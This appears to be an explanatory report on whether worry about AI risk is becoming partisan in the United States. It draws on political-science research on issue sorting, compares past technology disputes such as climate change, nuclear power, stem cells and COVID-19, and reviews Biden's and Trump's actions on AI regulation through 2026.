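# Signposts that AI risk is sorting along party lines in the United States

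## What does it mean for a risk to sort along party lines?

Political scientists say an issue has sorted when people's positions on it have come to match their party. Supporters of the two main US parties, the Democrats and the Republicans, now disagree about most large policy questions. In the 1950s, a person's party did not predict their views on abortion, gun control or defence spending (O'Brian, *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, 2020). Thirty or forty years later, it predicted their views on all three. Climate change is the familiar example of sorting in disputes over technology and its dangers.

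The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer candidate for this kind of sorting. "AI risk" covers worries that people will lose control of very capable systems, that the systems will take jobs, that data centres will burden the places that host them, and that companies are developing the technology faster than anyone can check it. People also disagree about how much of this the government should regulate. Opinions on these questions may sort at different speeds, or not at all. The term "AI safety" has also had several meanings. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from 2024, traced it from researchers' fear of a machine with its own hostile agenda, through concern about racial bias in algorithms, to Elon Musk's campaign to make it mean fewer limits on what a chatbot may say. A Democrat and a Republican could therefore both tell a pollster that they favour AI safety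 while wanting opposite things. Despite its headline, the article cited no votes or polls, so it is evidence that the term has rival meanings, but not yet that opinion is sorting by party.

### Sorting, polarization, salience and ownership

People often say that an issue has "polarized" when they mean that it has sorted. An issue polarizes when positions on it move towards opposite extremes. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, Fiorina argues that the two processes are logically independent and illustrates this with invented electorates. In a smaller example, suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans each choose between strict rules for AI developers, light rules and no rules.

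| | Democrats (strict / light / none) | Republicans (strict / light / none) | All 200 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 60 / 80 / 60 |
| After sorting alone | 50 / 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 60 / 80 / 60 |
| After polarization alone | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 100 |

If support for strict rules is scored as 1, light rules as 0 and no rules as −1, the average voter scores 0 in every row. After sorting, party is a good predictor of opinion, but the national totals are the same as before, so a poll that reported only those totals would show no change. After polarization, no voters remain in the middle, but knowing a voter's party still doesn't help predict their opinion.

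Voters can move from the top row to the middle one by changing their views to fit their party or changing their party to fit their views. Fiorina calls both conversion. The same shift can happen through replacement, in which nobody changes but new voters with more consistent combinations of views replace earlier ones over decades. If a party divide over AI opens among voters within a few years, it will be mostly the result of conversion.

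Scholars dispute how well the distinction between sorting and polarization describes the country. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All*, rejects Fiorina's claim that only politicians and activists have polarized, citing research that finds ordinary voters have too. Mason (2015) argues that sorting itself increases social polarization. Fiorina accepts that sorting pulls the two parties apart, but worries that when writers call this "partisan polarization," the word "partisan" tends to drop out and readers forget that as much as 40 percent of the electorate claims no party. These disputes don't justify merging the terms. The practical question for AI is whether party predicts position, which it can do even if most people stay moderate.

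Salience, the weight voters give an issue, is also different from sorting. The 200 voters in the table could sort on AI even if they all ranked it last among their concerns, and they could all grow more alarmed about it without sorting. But salience may affect how voters sort. O'Brian cites research in which voters tended to change party over an issue they found important and to change their opinion over one they did not.

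Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other, as Americans have long believed of Democrats on the environment. It is a poor test of sorting. Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) found that partisans already think their own party is more competent on these issues, so reminding people which party owns an issue affects only independents. If partisans trust their own party more on AI, that may reflect only party loyalty.

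### The usual account: politicians move first

Most political scientists who study sorting think it starts with politicians. In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) worked out the sequence for racial desegregation using congressional roll calls from 1945 to 1980 and fifteen national surveys. Politicians in the two parties begin to take different positions, and voters notice. Voters who care about the issue then warm to one party and cool towards the other. Party and opinion line up across the electorate only after that.

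The dates are consistent with voters following Congress. The parties in the Senate began to shift on race in 1959, after an election that replaced liberal northern Republicans with liberal Democrats. When voters were asked in 1960 which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 55.9% saw no difference, 22.7% named the Democrats, and 21.3% named the Republicans. The first sign of a party divide in voters' own racial attitudes came in 1963. Carmines and Stimson then tested whether votes in Congress helped to predict later change among voters. Adding the Senate's votes from four years earlier to the model reduced the unexplained variation by 11%, and also adding the House's votes from two years earlier raised the reduction to 34%. Voters' feelings towards the parties reduced it by 57% on their own, and once those feelings were in the model, votes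 in Congress explained nothing more. That is what one would expect if votes in Congress affect voters only by changing how they see and feel about the parties.

The four-year delay comes from a single issue and may not hold for others. Carmines and Stimson chose it after looking at the same two series that the model had to explain, and they filled in the years between elections by assuming that voters' perceptions and feelings had not changed. Adams argues in *Abortion* that abortion followed the same sequence, but it took much longer. On Fiorina's account, party convention delegates had begun to diverge before *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to follow.

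John Zaller's 1992 book on the origins of mass opinion explains in three steps why voters follow political elites. A person receives a political message, which takes some attention to the news. The person then accepts or rejects it, largely according to who sent it. When a pollster calls, the person answers from whichever accepted messages come to mind. An elite cue is a public statement or act, carried by the media, from which followers infer what people like them should think. In O'Brian's illustration, a well-informed liberal knows to discount Fox News and trust MSNBC, while a poorly informed one hears little, or takes in some of both. So the partisan gap should appear first among attentive partisans, and later and smaller among everyone else. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) gives figures for the best-informed quarter of registered voters in 2008. Among them, 73% of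 those who did not favour higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who did, though the two questions have no obvious connection other than party.

How readily voters follow their party depends partly on how far apart the parties are and how well voters understand the policy. Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* argues that as leaders moved apart, most Americans sorted without becoming more extreme. He tested the mechanism in an experiment, *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (2010), which showed some people moderate party positions and others polarized ones. According to Algara's *Introduction to American Politics*, people more often adopted their party's position when the parties stood far apart. In research that LSE (2019) published, Democrats followed their party whether it favored sales or income taxes, until the researchers told them that sales taxes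 fall hardest on the poor. Most voters know little about rules for AI developers, so this evidence suggests they will follow their party readily for now, and less readily once they understand what the rules would do.

Gabriel Lenz takes the boldest position, that voters mostly pick a politician for reasons other than policy and then adopt the politician's policies. He illustrated it in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists* with a survey from the 2012 presidential campaign. In that survey, 74% of people who wanted abortion always legal approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who wanted it never legal. The pattern disappeared among the 40% or so who did not know where the parties stood on abortion. A single survey cannot rule out that shared values produce both opinions, but Lenz's book rests on repeated interviews with the same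 people, which is much better evidence. The book also finds that partisans give these adopted opinions little weight when they vote, which makes polls harder to interpret.

### The rival account: voters or events move first

O'Brian thinks this gets the order wrong, or at least leaves out the beginning. Using polls that go back to the 1930s, he finds that people with conservative views on race also tended to hold conservative views on abortion, guns and women's rights, long before the parties took positions on those questions. The same combination of views appears even among people who do not know where the parties stand, so they can hardly have copied it from party leaders.

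Democratic leaders had kept civil rights off the agenda because it split their coalition, but the rise of the civil rights movement made that impossible. Once the parties divided on race in the 1960s, racial conservatives moved into the Republican party and brought their other opinions with them. Republican candidates then had a reason to oppose abortion, both to win primaries and to attract the remaining conservative Democrats. Activists who tried to combine issues differently tended to fail. Many founders of the anti-abortion movement, for example, were liberals who tried unsuccessfully to join it to progressive causes.

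In O'Brian's model, leaders and voters influence each other. Politicians read the half-formed opinions of their likely supporters and take a side accordingly, and their cues then harden the division. Zaller now partly agrees. He says that politicians follow latent opinion, which polls may miss but which could surface later, more often than he allowed in his book. He also says that cues chosen this way have less effect than he had claimed.

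If leaders move first, voters' opinions on AI should stay mixed until prominent Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides. If O'Brian is right, worry about AI should already be linked to older divides, such as attitudes to business or regulation, before any party has a position. A politician's statement is worth recording in either case, because it can be an early sign of sorting even if it doesn't cause it.

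### Two measures

The partisan gap measures sorting among voters:

partisan gap = % of Democrats giving an answer − % of Republicans giving it

In the sorted electorate above, 50% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans want strict rules, a gap of +40 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that Republicans give the answer more often. Carmines and Stimson tracked desegregation similarly, by subtracting the average Republican position from the average Democratic one. The gap doesn't show the level of support in each party, so readers also need both percentages. If support for strict rules rose from 30% to 80% among Democrats and from 30% to 60% among Republicans, the gap would be +20 points, but majorities of both parties would want strict rules.

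For legislators the equivalent is the party difference score:

party difference score = | % of Democrats voting yes − % of Republicans voting yes |

A roll call's score is the absolute difference between the percentage of Democrats and the percentage of Republicans who vote for a bill, so it runs from 0 to 100. A roll call that scores 90 or more is a party-line vote. If 48 of 50 Democrats and 2 of 50 Republicans vote for a bill, the percentages are 96 and 4, and the score is 92. If 45 Republicans had voted for it instead of 2, the score would have been 6.

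### Bills and money

Much of the legislative fight concerns frontier AI bills, which require developers of the most capable models to take safety measures, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious incidents. Congress and state legislatures can both pass such bills, so a federal law could override state laws, which is called preemption. Under "floor preemption," the federal rule sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force.

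Votes on preemption are hard to interpret as votes on AI risk. A conservative may oppose preemption because they support states' rights, and someone who fears AI may accept it in exchange for a federal safety rule. In *The Flood*, Leicht considers such a bargain and expects that most of the child safety groups, labour unions and populists now mobilizing against hands-off AI policy would refuse it.

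A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its spending shows what its donors want and whom they think they can work with. When a super PAC backs friendly candidates in both parties, that suggests the issue has not sorted along party lines.

### What makes a signpost good

A signpost is an observable event or measure, named in advance, that should be more common if an issue is sorting along party lines than if it is not. A good signpost appears early and rarely appears when no sorting follows, and anyone can check it.

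These virtues are hard to combine. A wide partisan gap among voters is very convincing evidence, but on abortion it appeared nearly two decades after the activists had moved, far too late to serve as a warning. Speeches come early but are easy to make. Carmines and Stimson stress that politicians send out many cues, that the electorate ignores most of them, and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones voters will respond to. If a signal appears before eight in ten issues that sort and six in ten that never do, seeing it should barely change our estimate of whether an issue will sort.

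Scholars rely heavily on roll-call votes because they are easy to check. Carmines and Stimson acknowledged that presidents do a great deal to shape what a party stands for, but they counted votes in Congress because those are public, frequent and easy to quantify.

### Why people watch for it

The usual fear is that sorting leads to deadlock. Fiorina, in *Party Sorting and Democratic Politics*, argues that leaders of sorted parties find less common ground and, when the parties are evenly matched, have less interest in looking for it. Some people who work to prevent disasters from advanced AI expect the same for their cause. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post by a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, warns of serious trouble if AI becomes a left-right issue, and says this is "almost inevitably" what is happening. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* proposes that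 the movement fight for licensing, treaties and control over computing power but stay out of arguments over immigration or the Middle East, because those arguments make the movement less credible to people who do not already agree with it. That might keep AI safety from becoming associated with a party, but it would not help if the parties divided over licensing itself.

Other advocates reply that this fear is exaggerated. They point out that many major policies began as one party's cause, and that an idea that offends nobody is easy to ignore. They add that a party that adopts an issue supplies sympathetic officials in the agencies, as well as votes when it has a majority.

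Neither side offers much beyond argument and analogy, and the answer probably depends on the policy. One party could pass a rule on incident reporting in a single session, and its opponents might never bother to repeal it. A licensing system or a treaty has to survive governments of both parties, so a hostile party is a much bigger problem for it than an indifferent one.

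## Which signals came first when earlier technology risks became partisan?

Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about climate change, nuclear power, embryonic stem cell research and COVID-19. The same five signals can be dated in each dispute: a president or party platform takes a side, news coverage includes cues about where the parties stand, interest groups fund one side, Congress votes along party lines, and a lasting partisan gap opens among voters. If politicians lead and voters follow, as the usual account holds, the voter gap should come last.

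A national poll of a thousand people includes perhaps 300 supporters of each party, and chance alone can produce a gap of 8 percentage points between groups of that size. A partisan gap can therefore reasonably be called lasting if it reaches 10 points and stays at least that large in later surveys that ask the same question.

### Climate change: the Senate agrees, then the parties divide

On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that spared developing countries from new limits on emissions or would seriously harm the American economy. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored the resolution. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists yes votes from the conservative Republicans Jesse Helms and James Inhofe and the liberal Democrats Paul Wellstone and Barbara Boxer.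 ProPublica's *Senate Vote 205* counts 54 Republicans and 41 Democrats in favor, with five senators not voting. Because no senator voted against the resolution, the party difference score was 0, the lowest possible.

Governments were due to negotiate the treaty in Kyoto that December. In early October the Clinton administration began a campaign to win public support for it, starting with a White House conference. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, report two national surveys that they timed to fall on either side of the campaign. They interviewed 688 adults between 1 September and 5 October, and a fresh sample of 725 between 20 December and 13 February. The same researchers gave the figures for strong partisans in Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*:

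| Strong partisans who agreed that | Before: Democrats / Republicans | Gap | After: Democrats / Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the world has been warming | 72% / 68% | +4 | 86% / 69% | +17 |
| it will warm in the future | 75% / 67% | +8 | 76% / 55% | +21 |
| government should limit air pollution by business | 88% / 84% | +4 | 93% / 80% | +13 |
| countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% / 67% | +7 | 84% / 70% | +14 |

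The gap widened on all four questions within a few months. National totals hardly moved, so anyone who looked only at them would have concluded that the debate had no effect. The share of all adults who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%, and the share who wanted the government to do "a great deal" or "quite a bit" about it went from 59% to 57%.

Strong partisans were only part of each sample, so chance could account for some of the movement on any one question. Chance is less likely to explain why all four questions moved in the same direction. Large majorities in both parties still wanted limits on pollution. Four in five strong Republicans thought the government should restrict what businesses put into the air, even though strong Republicans had become less sure that the world would keep warming.

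Three of the five signals arrived together that autumn. President Clinton and Vice President Gore argued for action while many prominent Republicans and conservatives expressed doubt, and news reports carried both messages. Businesses and advocacy groups paid for advertising. The third signal came from talk radio, and a 2008 Gallup article dated the attacks on climate science by conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh to the 1990s, and to 1997 in particular. Political scientists have since counted party cues in climate news, but the effect of Clinton's speeches is very hard to separate from that of the advertisements or the radio hosts, because voters heard all of them in the same few weeks.

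During the Kyoto debate, Krosnick and colleagues found that party gaps grew more among people who said they knew less about global warming. Zaller's theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that attentive people pick up party cues first. The gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on whether the world had been warming grew from 1 point to 20 among people who reported knowing little or nothing, and from 9 to 11 among those who reported knowing a moderate amount or a lot. On whether the world would go on warming, the gap grew by 29 points in the first group and shrank by 12 in the second.

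The researchers' explanation is that people with weak opinions are the most likely to adopt the view of a leader they trust. That is compatible with Zaller if the coverage was so heavy that even people who knew little about the climate heard where the parties stood. A strong partisan who knows nothing about greenhouse gases may still follow politics closely. The pattern did not last into the next decade, when the partisan gap was much wider among people who thought they understood the subject.

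### Congress divides more slowly

Within a year of the unanimous Byrd–Hagel vote, the House was arguing over climate change. A committee had told the Environmental Protection Agency to stop running educational programmes on global warming, and on 23 July 1998 the House voted 226–198 to lift the ban, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming Gag Rule* (1998). Democrats held fewer than 210 seats, so some Republicans must have voted to lift it. The House had not yet split cleanly along party lines on the issue.

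Clinton never sent the Kyoto treaty to the Senate for approval. In March 2001 President George W. Bush abandoned a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants and rejected the treaty. From then on, the leaders of the two parties openly took opposing positions.

The Senate held its first vote on climate legislation on 30 October 2003, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003). The bill, sponsored by Republican John McCain and Democrat Joe Lieberman, would have required the country to return its greenhouse gas emissions to their 2000 level by 2010. The sponsors had said they would regard more than 40 votes as a success. They lost 43–55, and McCain concluded that "you can only win by marshaling public opinion," as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman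 Global Warming Bill* (2003).

AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) shows that Democrats voted 36–10 in favour and Republicans 45–6 against. Bush also opposed the amendment. It had the support of 78.3% of Democrats and 11.8% of Republicans, a party difference score of 66.5. Several of the Democrats who voted no, including Byrd, both Louisiana senators and both North Dakota senators, came from states that depended on coal, oil, farming or cars.

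In June 2009 the House voted 219–212 to pass the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions nationally. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* records Democrats as 211–44 in favour and Republicans as 168–8 against, which gives a score of 78.2. Republicans were by now almost unanimous, but the score stayed under 90 because 44 Democrats opposed the bill. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* attributes their opposition largely to regional worries about farming and coal power. Had they voted with their party, the score would have been about 95.

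The House had also held a procedural vote on the terms for debating Waxman–Markey. Democrats voted 232–16 in favour and every Republican who took part voted against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 465*. The score of 93.5 made this the first of these climate votes to qualify as a party-line vote. But members of Congress routinely support their leaders on procedure, whatever they think of the bill. At least 20 Democrats must have voted to bring the bill to the floor and then voted against it.

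The Republican platform changed later still. The 2008 platform, adopted when McCain was the nominee, accepted that human activity had increased the amount of carbon in the atmosphere and called for measured steps in response. The 2012 platform instead criticized the Obama administration for treating climate change as a severe threat to national security. Someone who relied on the platform to detect the partisan divide would have noticed it about fifteen years after Kyoto.

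### The voters' gap opens in stages

The longest record of climate opinion by party comes from Gallup's surveys. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, analysed six of the questions, including one on when the effects of global warming will begin. These are the shares who answered that they already had, for selected years:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | All adults |
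|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | +4 | 48% |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | +12 | 54% |
| 2002 | 47% | 57% | +10 | 53% |
| 2003 | 42% | 60% | +18 | 51% |
| 2005 | 41% | 64% | +23 | 53% |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | +34 | 61% |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | +41 | 50% |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | +34 | 59% |

Gallup also published slightly different figures for 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. In both versions, the parties differed little that year. By the 10-point rule, the lasting gap dates from 2001, though it may have opened earlier, since the series has no surveys from 1998 to 2000. The gap passed 20 points in 2005 and stayed above that level through 2016.

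The survey takes place each March, and Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, so his decision cannot explain much of that year's 12-point gap. A year later the gap was 10 points. The decision, which looks in hindsight like the obvious turning point, had no visible immediate effect on what voters believed about the climate. This may be partly because the attacks of September 2001 had pushed most other subjects out of the news.

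The table also shows that the partisan gap grew between 1997 and 2008 mainly because more Democrats came to think the effects had begun. Their share rose by 24 points, while the Republican share fell by 6. Democrats also moved more in the autumn of 1997, when the share who thought the world had been warming rose by 14 points among strong Democrats and 1 point among strong Republicans. Republicans turned sharply sceptical only after 2008. The share of Republicans who thought the effects had begun dropped from 42% to 29% between 2008 and 2010, and the share who thought most scientists believed in warming fell from 54% to 38%.

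Dunlap and colleagues link that second movement to Barack Obama's election and the campaign against climate legislation. Conservative donors, led by Charles and David Koch, funded groups that supported Republican candidates and pressed them to take very conservative positions. One such group, Americans for Prosperity, was a major force behind the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and helped turn its anger against the climate bill. Unlike the advertising of 1997, this money was clearly tied to one party's candidates. Oil and gas companies had given mostly to Republicans throughout the 1990s, but that was before voters divided over the climate, so their donations do little to show when the change happened.

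The recession may instead explain part of the fall. The share of Democrats who believed that the effects had begun also fell, by 6 points between 2008 and 2010, and voters may have had less patience for environmental problems while they were losing their jobs. But the recession does not explain why the share fell twice as much among Republicans.

The date when global warming appears to have become partisan depends heavily on which poll question is used. In 2001, Democrats and Republicans were 12 points apart on whether its effects had begun, but 22 points apart on whether they personally worried "a great deal" about it. Republicans were also 21 points more likely to think that the news exaggerated the problem. The gap was only 10 points on whether most scientists believed in warming. All six gaps widened between 2001 and 2008, and five were wider still in 2016. *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern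 About Global Warming* (Norman, 2017) reported that 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans worried a great deal in 2017, though its figures for Democrats run a few points higher than those in the earlier analysis.

Education widened the gap. From 2001 to 2008, 58% of Democrats without a college degree and 43% of similar Republicans thought the effects had begun, a difference of 15 points. Among college graduates the figures were 79% and 49%, a difference of 30. Dividing people by how well they thought they understood the subject gives an even stronger contrast:

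| Period | Gap among those who did not understand warming very well | Gap among those who did |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | +16 | +39 |
| 2010–2016 | +28 | +51 |

Zaller's theory predicts this pattern, but the Kyoto surveys found the reverse. Both findings could be right. During a burst of publicity, people with no opinion may adopt one and then abandon it when coverage fades, while those who follow politics keep hearing from their own side for years. If so, a sudden widening of the gap between poorly informed Democrats and Republicans would be an early but unreliable sign. The later pattern deserves more weight because it comes from many more interviews, though it relies on people's own judgement of how much they understand.

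### Nuclear power: the platforms divide, Congress does not

Both parties promoted nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s. Their platforms diverged in 1976, when Democrats wanted to keep dependence on it to the minimum necessary and Republicans wanted to speed up its use. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed the commercial reprocessing of spent fuel because he feared that plutonium would spread to more countries. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981.

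Political spending began early, but not on behalf of a party. In 1976 the nuclear industry helped pay for a successful campaign against a California ballot measure that would have restricted new reactors.

The partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant on 28 March 1979 is the best example in these four histories of an event that changed opinion without politicians' help. Support for building reactors fell across the public, but the accident alarmed Democrats and Republicans alike, so it did not sort them by party. Congress never divided neatly along party lines either. When the Senate cut off money for the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1983, environmentalists won because conservatives who objected to the cost joined them.

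It is hard to say when voters split along party lines over nuclear power. In the 1970s the most striking divide was between men and women. By the 2000s Republicans consistently supported it more than Democrats did in national polls, so voters split at most about 25 years after the 1976 platforms, and possibly much sooner. The divide has been less lasting than the one over climate change. The Democratic platform endorsed nuclear power again in 2020, and in 2024 the Senate voted 88–2 for a bill to speed up licensing of new reactors.

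### Embryonic stem cells: a new question on an old divide

Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The cells could in principle develop into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. His position matched that of the anti-abortion movement, but his party was divided. Orrin Hatch, a conservative senator who opposed abortion, and Nancy Reagan, the former first lady, supported the research.

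Democrats made embryonic stem cell research part of the 2004 presidential campaign. Their platform promised to lift Bush's restrictions, and Ron Reagan, the late president's son, spoke in favour of the research at their convention. As with nuclear power, campaign money went into a ballot measure. Wealthy supporters funded the campaign for a California measure to spend three billion dollars on the research, and voters approved it that November.

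In May 2005 the House passed a bill to expand federal funding for embryonic stem cell research by 238–194, with Democrats voting 187–14 in favour and Republicans 180–50 against. The Senate passed it in July 2006 by 63–37, with Democrats 43–1 in favour and Republicans 36–19 against. The gap between the shares of each party voting in favour was about 71 percentage points in the House and 63 in the Senate. Even at the height of the dispute, more than a third of Republican senators sided with the Democrats. Bush then blocked the bill with the first veto of his presidency.

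Polls showed a partisan gap by the 2004 campaign, about three years after Bush's address, and some division probably existed from the start. Opinion on abortion had already split along party lines, and many people must have seen embryonic stem cell research as a version of the same issue. This fits O'Brian's account better than the usual one, because voters did not need a politician to tell them which side matched their existing beliefs.

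### COVID-19: two or three weeks

COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, and for several weeks it was not much of a partisan issue. On 28 February President Donald Trump told a rally that Democrats' criticism of his response was their "new hoax". By mid-March, pollsters found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to regard the virus as a major threat. The gap persisted through the arguments over closures, masks and vaccines.

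Geography may explain some of it, since the first large outbreaks hit places such as Seattle and New York, which have many Democrats. But party cues were also unusually frequent and clear. The president spoke about the virus almost every day in an election year, and news about it was hard to avoid. Climate change, by contrast, got weeks of heavy coverage followed by years in which most voters heard little about it.

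Congress mostly agreed while voters were dividing by party. In early March it approved 8.3 billion dollars of emergency spending with only three votes against across both chambers. Senate Democrats blocked a rescue package in a 47–47 procedural vote on 22 March, but three days later the Senate passed a revised version, worth about two trillion dollars, by 96–0. The first big party-line vote on a bill came on 15 May, when the House passed a further package by 208–199. Democrats voted 207–14 in favour and Republicans 184–1 against, which gives a score of about 93 (the gap in percentage points between the shares of each party voting in favour).

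### The dates side by side

The climate dates come from roll-call votes and a survey question that Gallup repeated for two decades. For the other three disputes, the public events are easy to date, but the date when the voter gap began is approximate.

| Signal | Climate change | Nuclear power | Stem cells | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President or platform takes a side | Oct 1997 (Clinton); Mar 2001 (Bush) | 1976 platforms | Aug 2001 | 28 Feb 2020 |
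| Party cues in the news | 1990s, heavy from autumn 1997 | 1976 campaign | 2001, heavier in 2004 | Late Feb 2020 |
| One-sided money | Autumn 1997 (advertising); 2009 (tied to Republicans) | 1976 (ballot measure) | 2004 (ballot measure) | No clear date |
| First party-line vote | June 2009, procedural | None among the major votes | None on the main bills | 22 Mar 2020, procedural; 15 May, on a bill |
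| Lasting partisan gap | By Mar 2001 | By the 2000s | By 2004 | Mid-Mar 2020 |
| Lag from first leader's position to voter gap | Up to 3 years 5 months | Up to about 25 years | Up to about 3 years | 2 to 3 weeks |

For climate change, the lag is about seven and a half years if measured to a 20-point gap, but only a few months if measured to the surveys of strong partisans around Kyoto. Measuring from the radio commentators of the early 1990s would lengthen it. No single figure from this table is a very reliable forecast for another issue.

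The order of the signals varied less than their timing. First a president or party platform took a side, and party cues appeared in the news at about the same time. Voters divided afterwards. Party-line votes came after voters had divided or did not come at all. Carmines and Stimson found a different order for race, with votes in Congress shifting about four years before public opinion.

Part of the difference comes from the cut-off. If it were 60 instead of 90, the Senate would count as divided over climate in 2003, two years before the voter gap reached 20 points, and the House would count as divided over stem cells in 2005. Regional interests kept the scores down. A Democrat from a coal state could oppose a climate bill without doubting the science, so a cut-off of 90 will miss many issues on which voters have sorted by party.

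Leaders also moved first on COVID-19, but without the usual delay of years. The partisan divisions lasted except on nuclear power, where Democratic leaders moved back towards the Republican position. Money is the least useful of the five signals because it tended to follow an industry's interests or a particular ballot measure and only sometimes lined up with a party.

All four disputes are on this list because they became partisan, so they cannot show how often the same signals appear with technologies that never become partisan.

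### Why a unanimous vote is weak reassurance

The first measured divergence between strong Democrats and strong Republicans over the climate came about five months after the Senate's 95–0 vote for Byrd–Hagel in 1997. Many of the senators who voted for it later split by party, so the Senate's division did not come from elections that replaced moderates with partisans, as happened when the parties began to shift on race. Sixty-seven of the 95 also voted on the McCain–Lieberman bill in 2003, and they split 30–37. Democrats among them voted 24–7 in favour and Republicans 30–5 against. The remaining yes vote came from Jim Jeffords, who had left the Republicans to become an independent. The group's party difference score was 63, almost as high as for the whole Senate.

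Senators who supported the Byrd–Hagel resolution in July 1997 and later split over McCain–Lieberman had not necessarily changed their minds. The resolution only set conditions for a climate treaty, so senators could support it whether they wanted a stronger agreement that also bound China and India or no agreement at all. Byrd and Hagel both voted against McCain–Lieberman, which was consistent with worrying about the cost of cutting emissions. Boxer and other liberal senators had agreed to the resolution's terms for a treaty without voting on whether the country should act.

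The 96–0 Senate vote of March 2020 was misleading for a different reason. Senators of both parties wanted to rescue the economy, but their agreement on that showed very little about how dangerous their voters thought the virus was.

A lopsided vote is better evidence that an issue has not split along party lines when the measure requires each side of the dispute to give something up. McCain–Lieberman limited emissions and set a date for meeting the limit, so voting for it meant accepting the cost of cutting emissions, and the agreement senators had shown in 1997 disappeared.

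## Have presidents and parties taken sides on AI risk?

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump took opposite sides on regulating AI, and most leaders of their parties now agree with them. It is much less clear whether the parties disagree about how dangerous AI is. Politicians who oppose regulation rarely claim that AI is safe. They more often argue that China will overtake the United States if American companies have to slow down.

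### The presidents divide over rules

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national security. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training an exceptionally large model and to share their safety test results. Other parts dealt with discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers, so someone could dislike the order without having an opinion on whether people might lose control of AI.

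In July 2024 the Republicans adopted a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They complained that the order held back innovation and forced left-wing ideas on developers, but did not mention loss of control. The Republican platform turned against the Democrats' position on AI in less than nine months, whereas on climate change this took until about fifteen years after the Kyoto Protocol. The speed on AI is partly luck, since the parties write platforms only every four years and 2024 was one of those years.

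Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for fewer rules, faster development, more data centres and more exports of American AI. The plan also addressed AI's dangers, with proposals to test the most capable models for threats to national security and to fund research on controlling AI systems.

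The administration then moved against state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of agreement between the parties, because Trump had dismissed the commission's Democrats in 2025.

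None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. No court had settled the question by late November.

These acts are better evidence of a party position than speeches are, because lawsuits and lost grants antagonize people. The White House has upset other Republicans with acts such as writing to Utah to oppose a frontier AI bill. But the acts mostly concern who should write the rules and how strict they should be, and a president could favour a single light national standard while still worrying about what AI might do.

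### Trump refuses to slow down

In September 2026 Trump told technology executives that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, and that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and everyone else. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that he has repeatedly said regulation could slow the country down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, some heads of AI companies were by then calling for a slowdown to give regulators time to catch up. Trump disagreed on the same grounds.

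On 29 September, the Associated Press reported, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. No court can enforce it. The Justice Department has since set up a task force on criminal uses of AI, including by foreign adversaries. Trump therefore accepts that AI can do harm and that companies should take precautions, but he disagrees with most Democrats about whether the government should require them. The accord also fits a more cynical reading, that Trump and the companies agreed to voluntary rules to head off binding ones, as presidents and companies often do.

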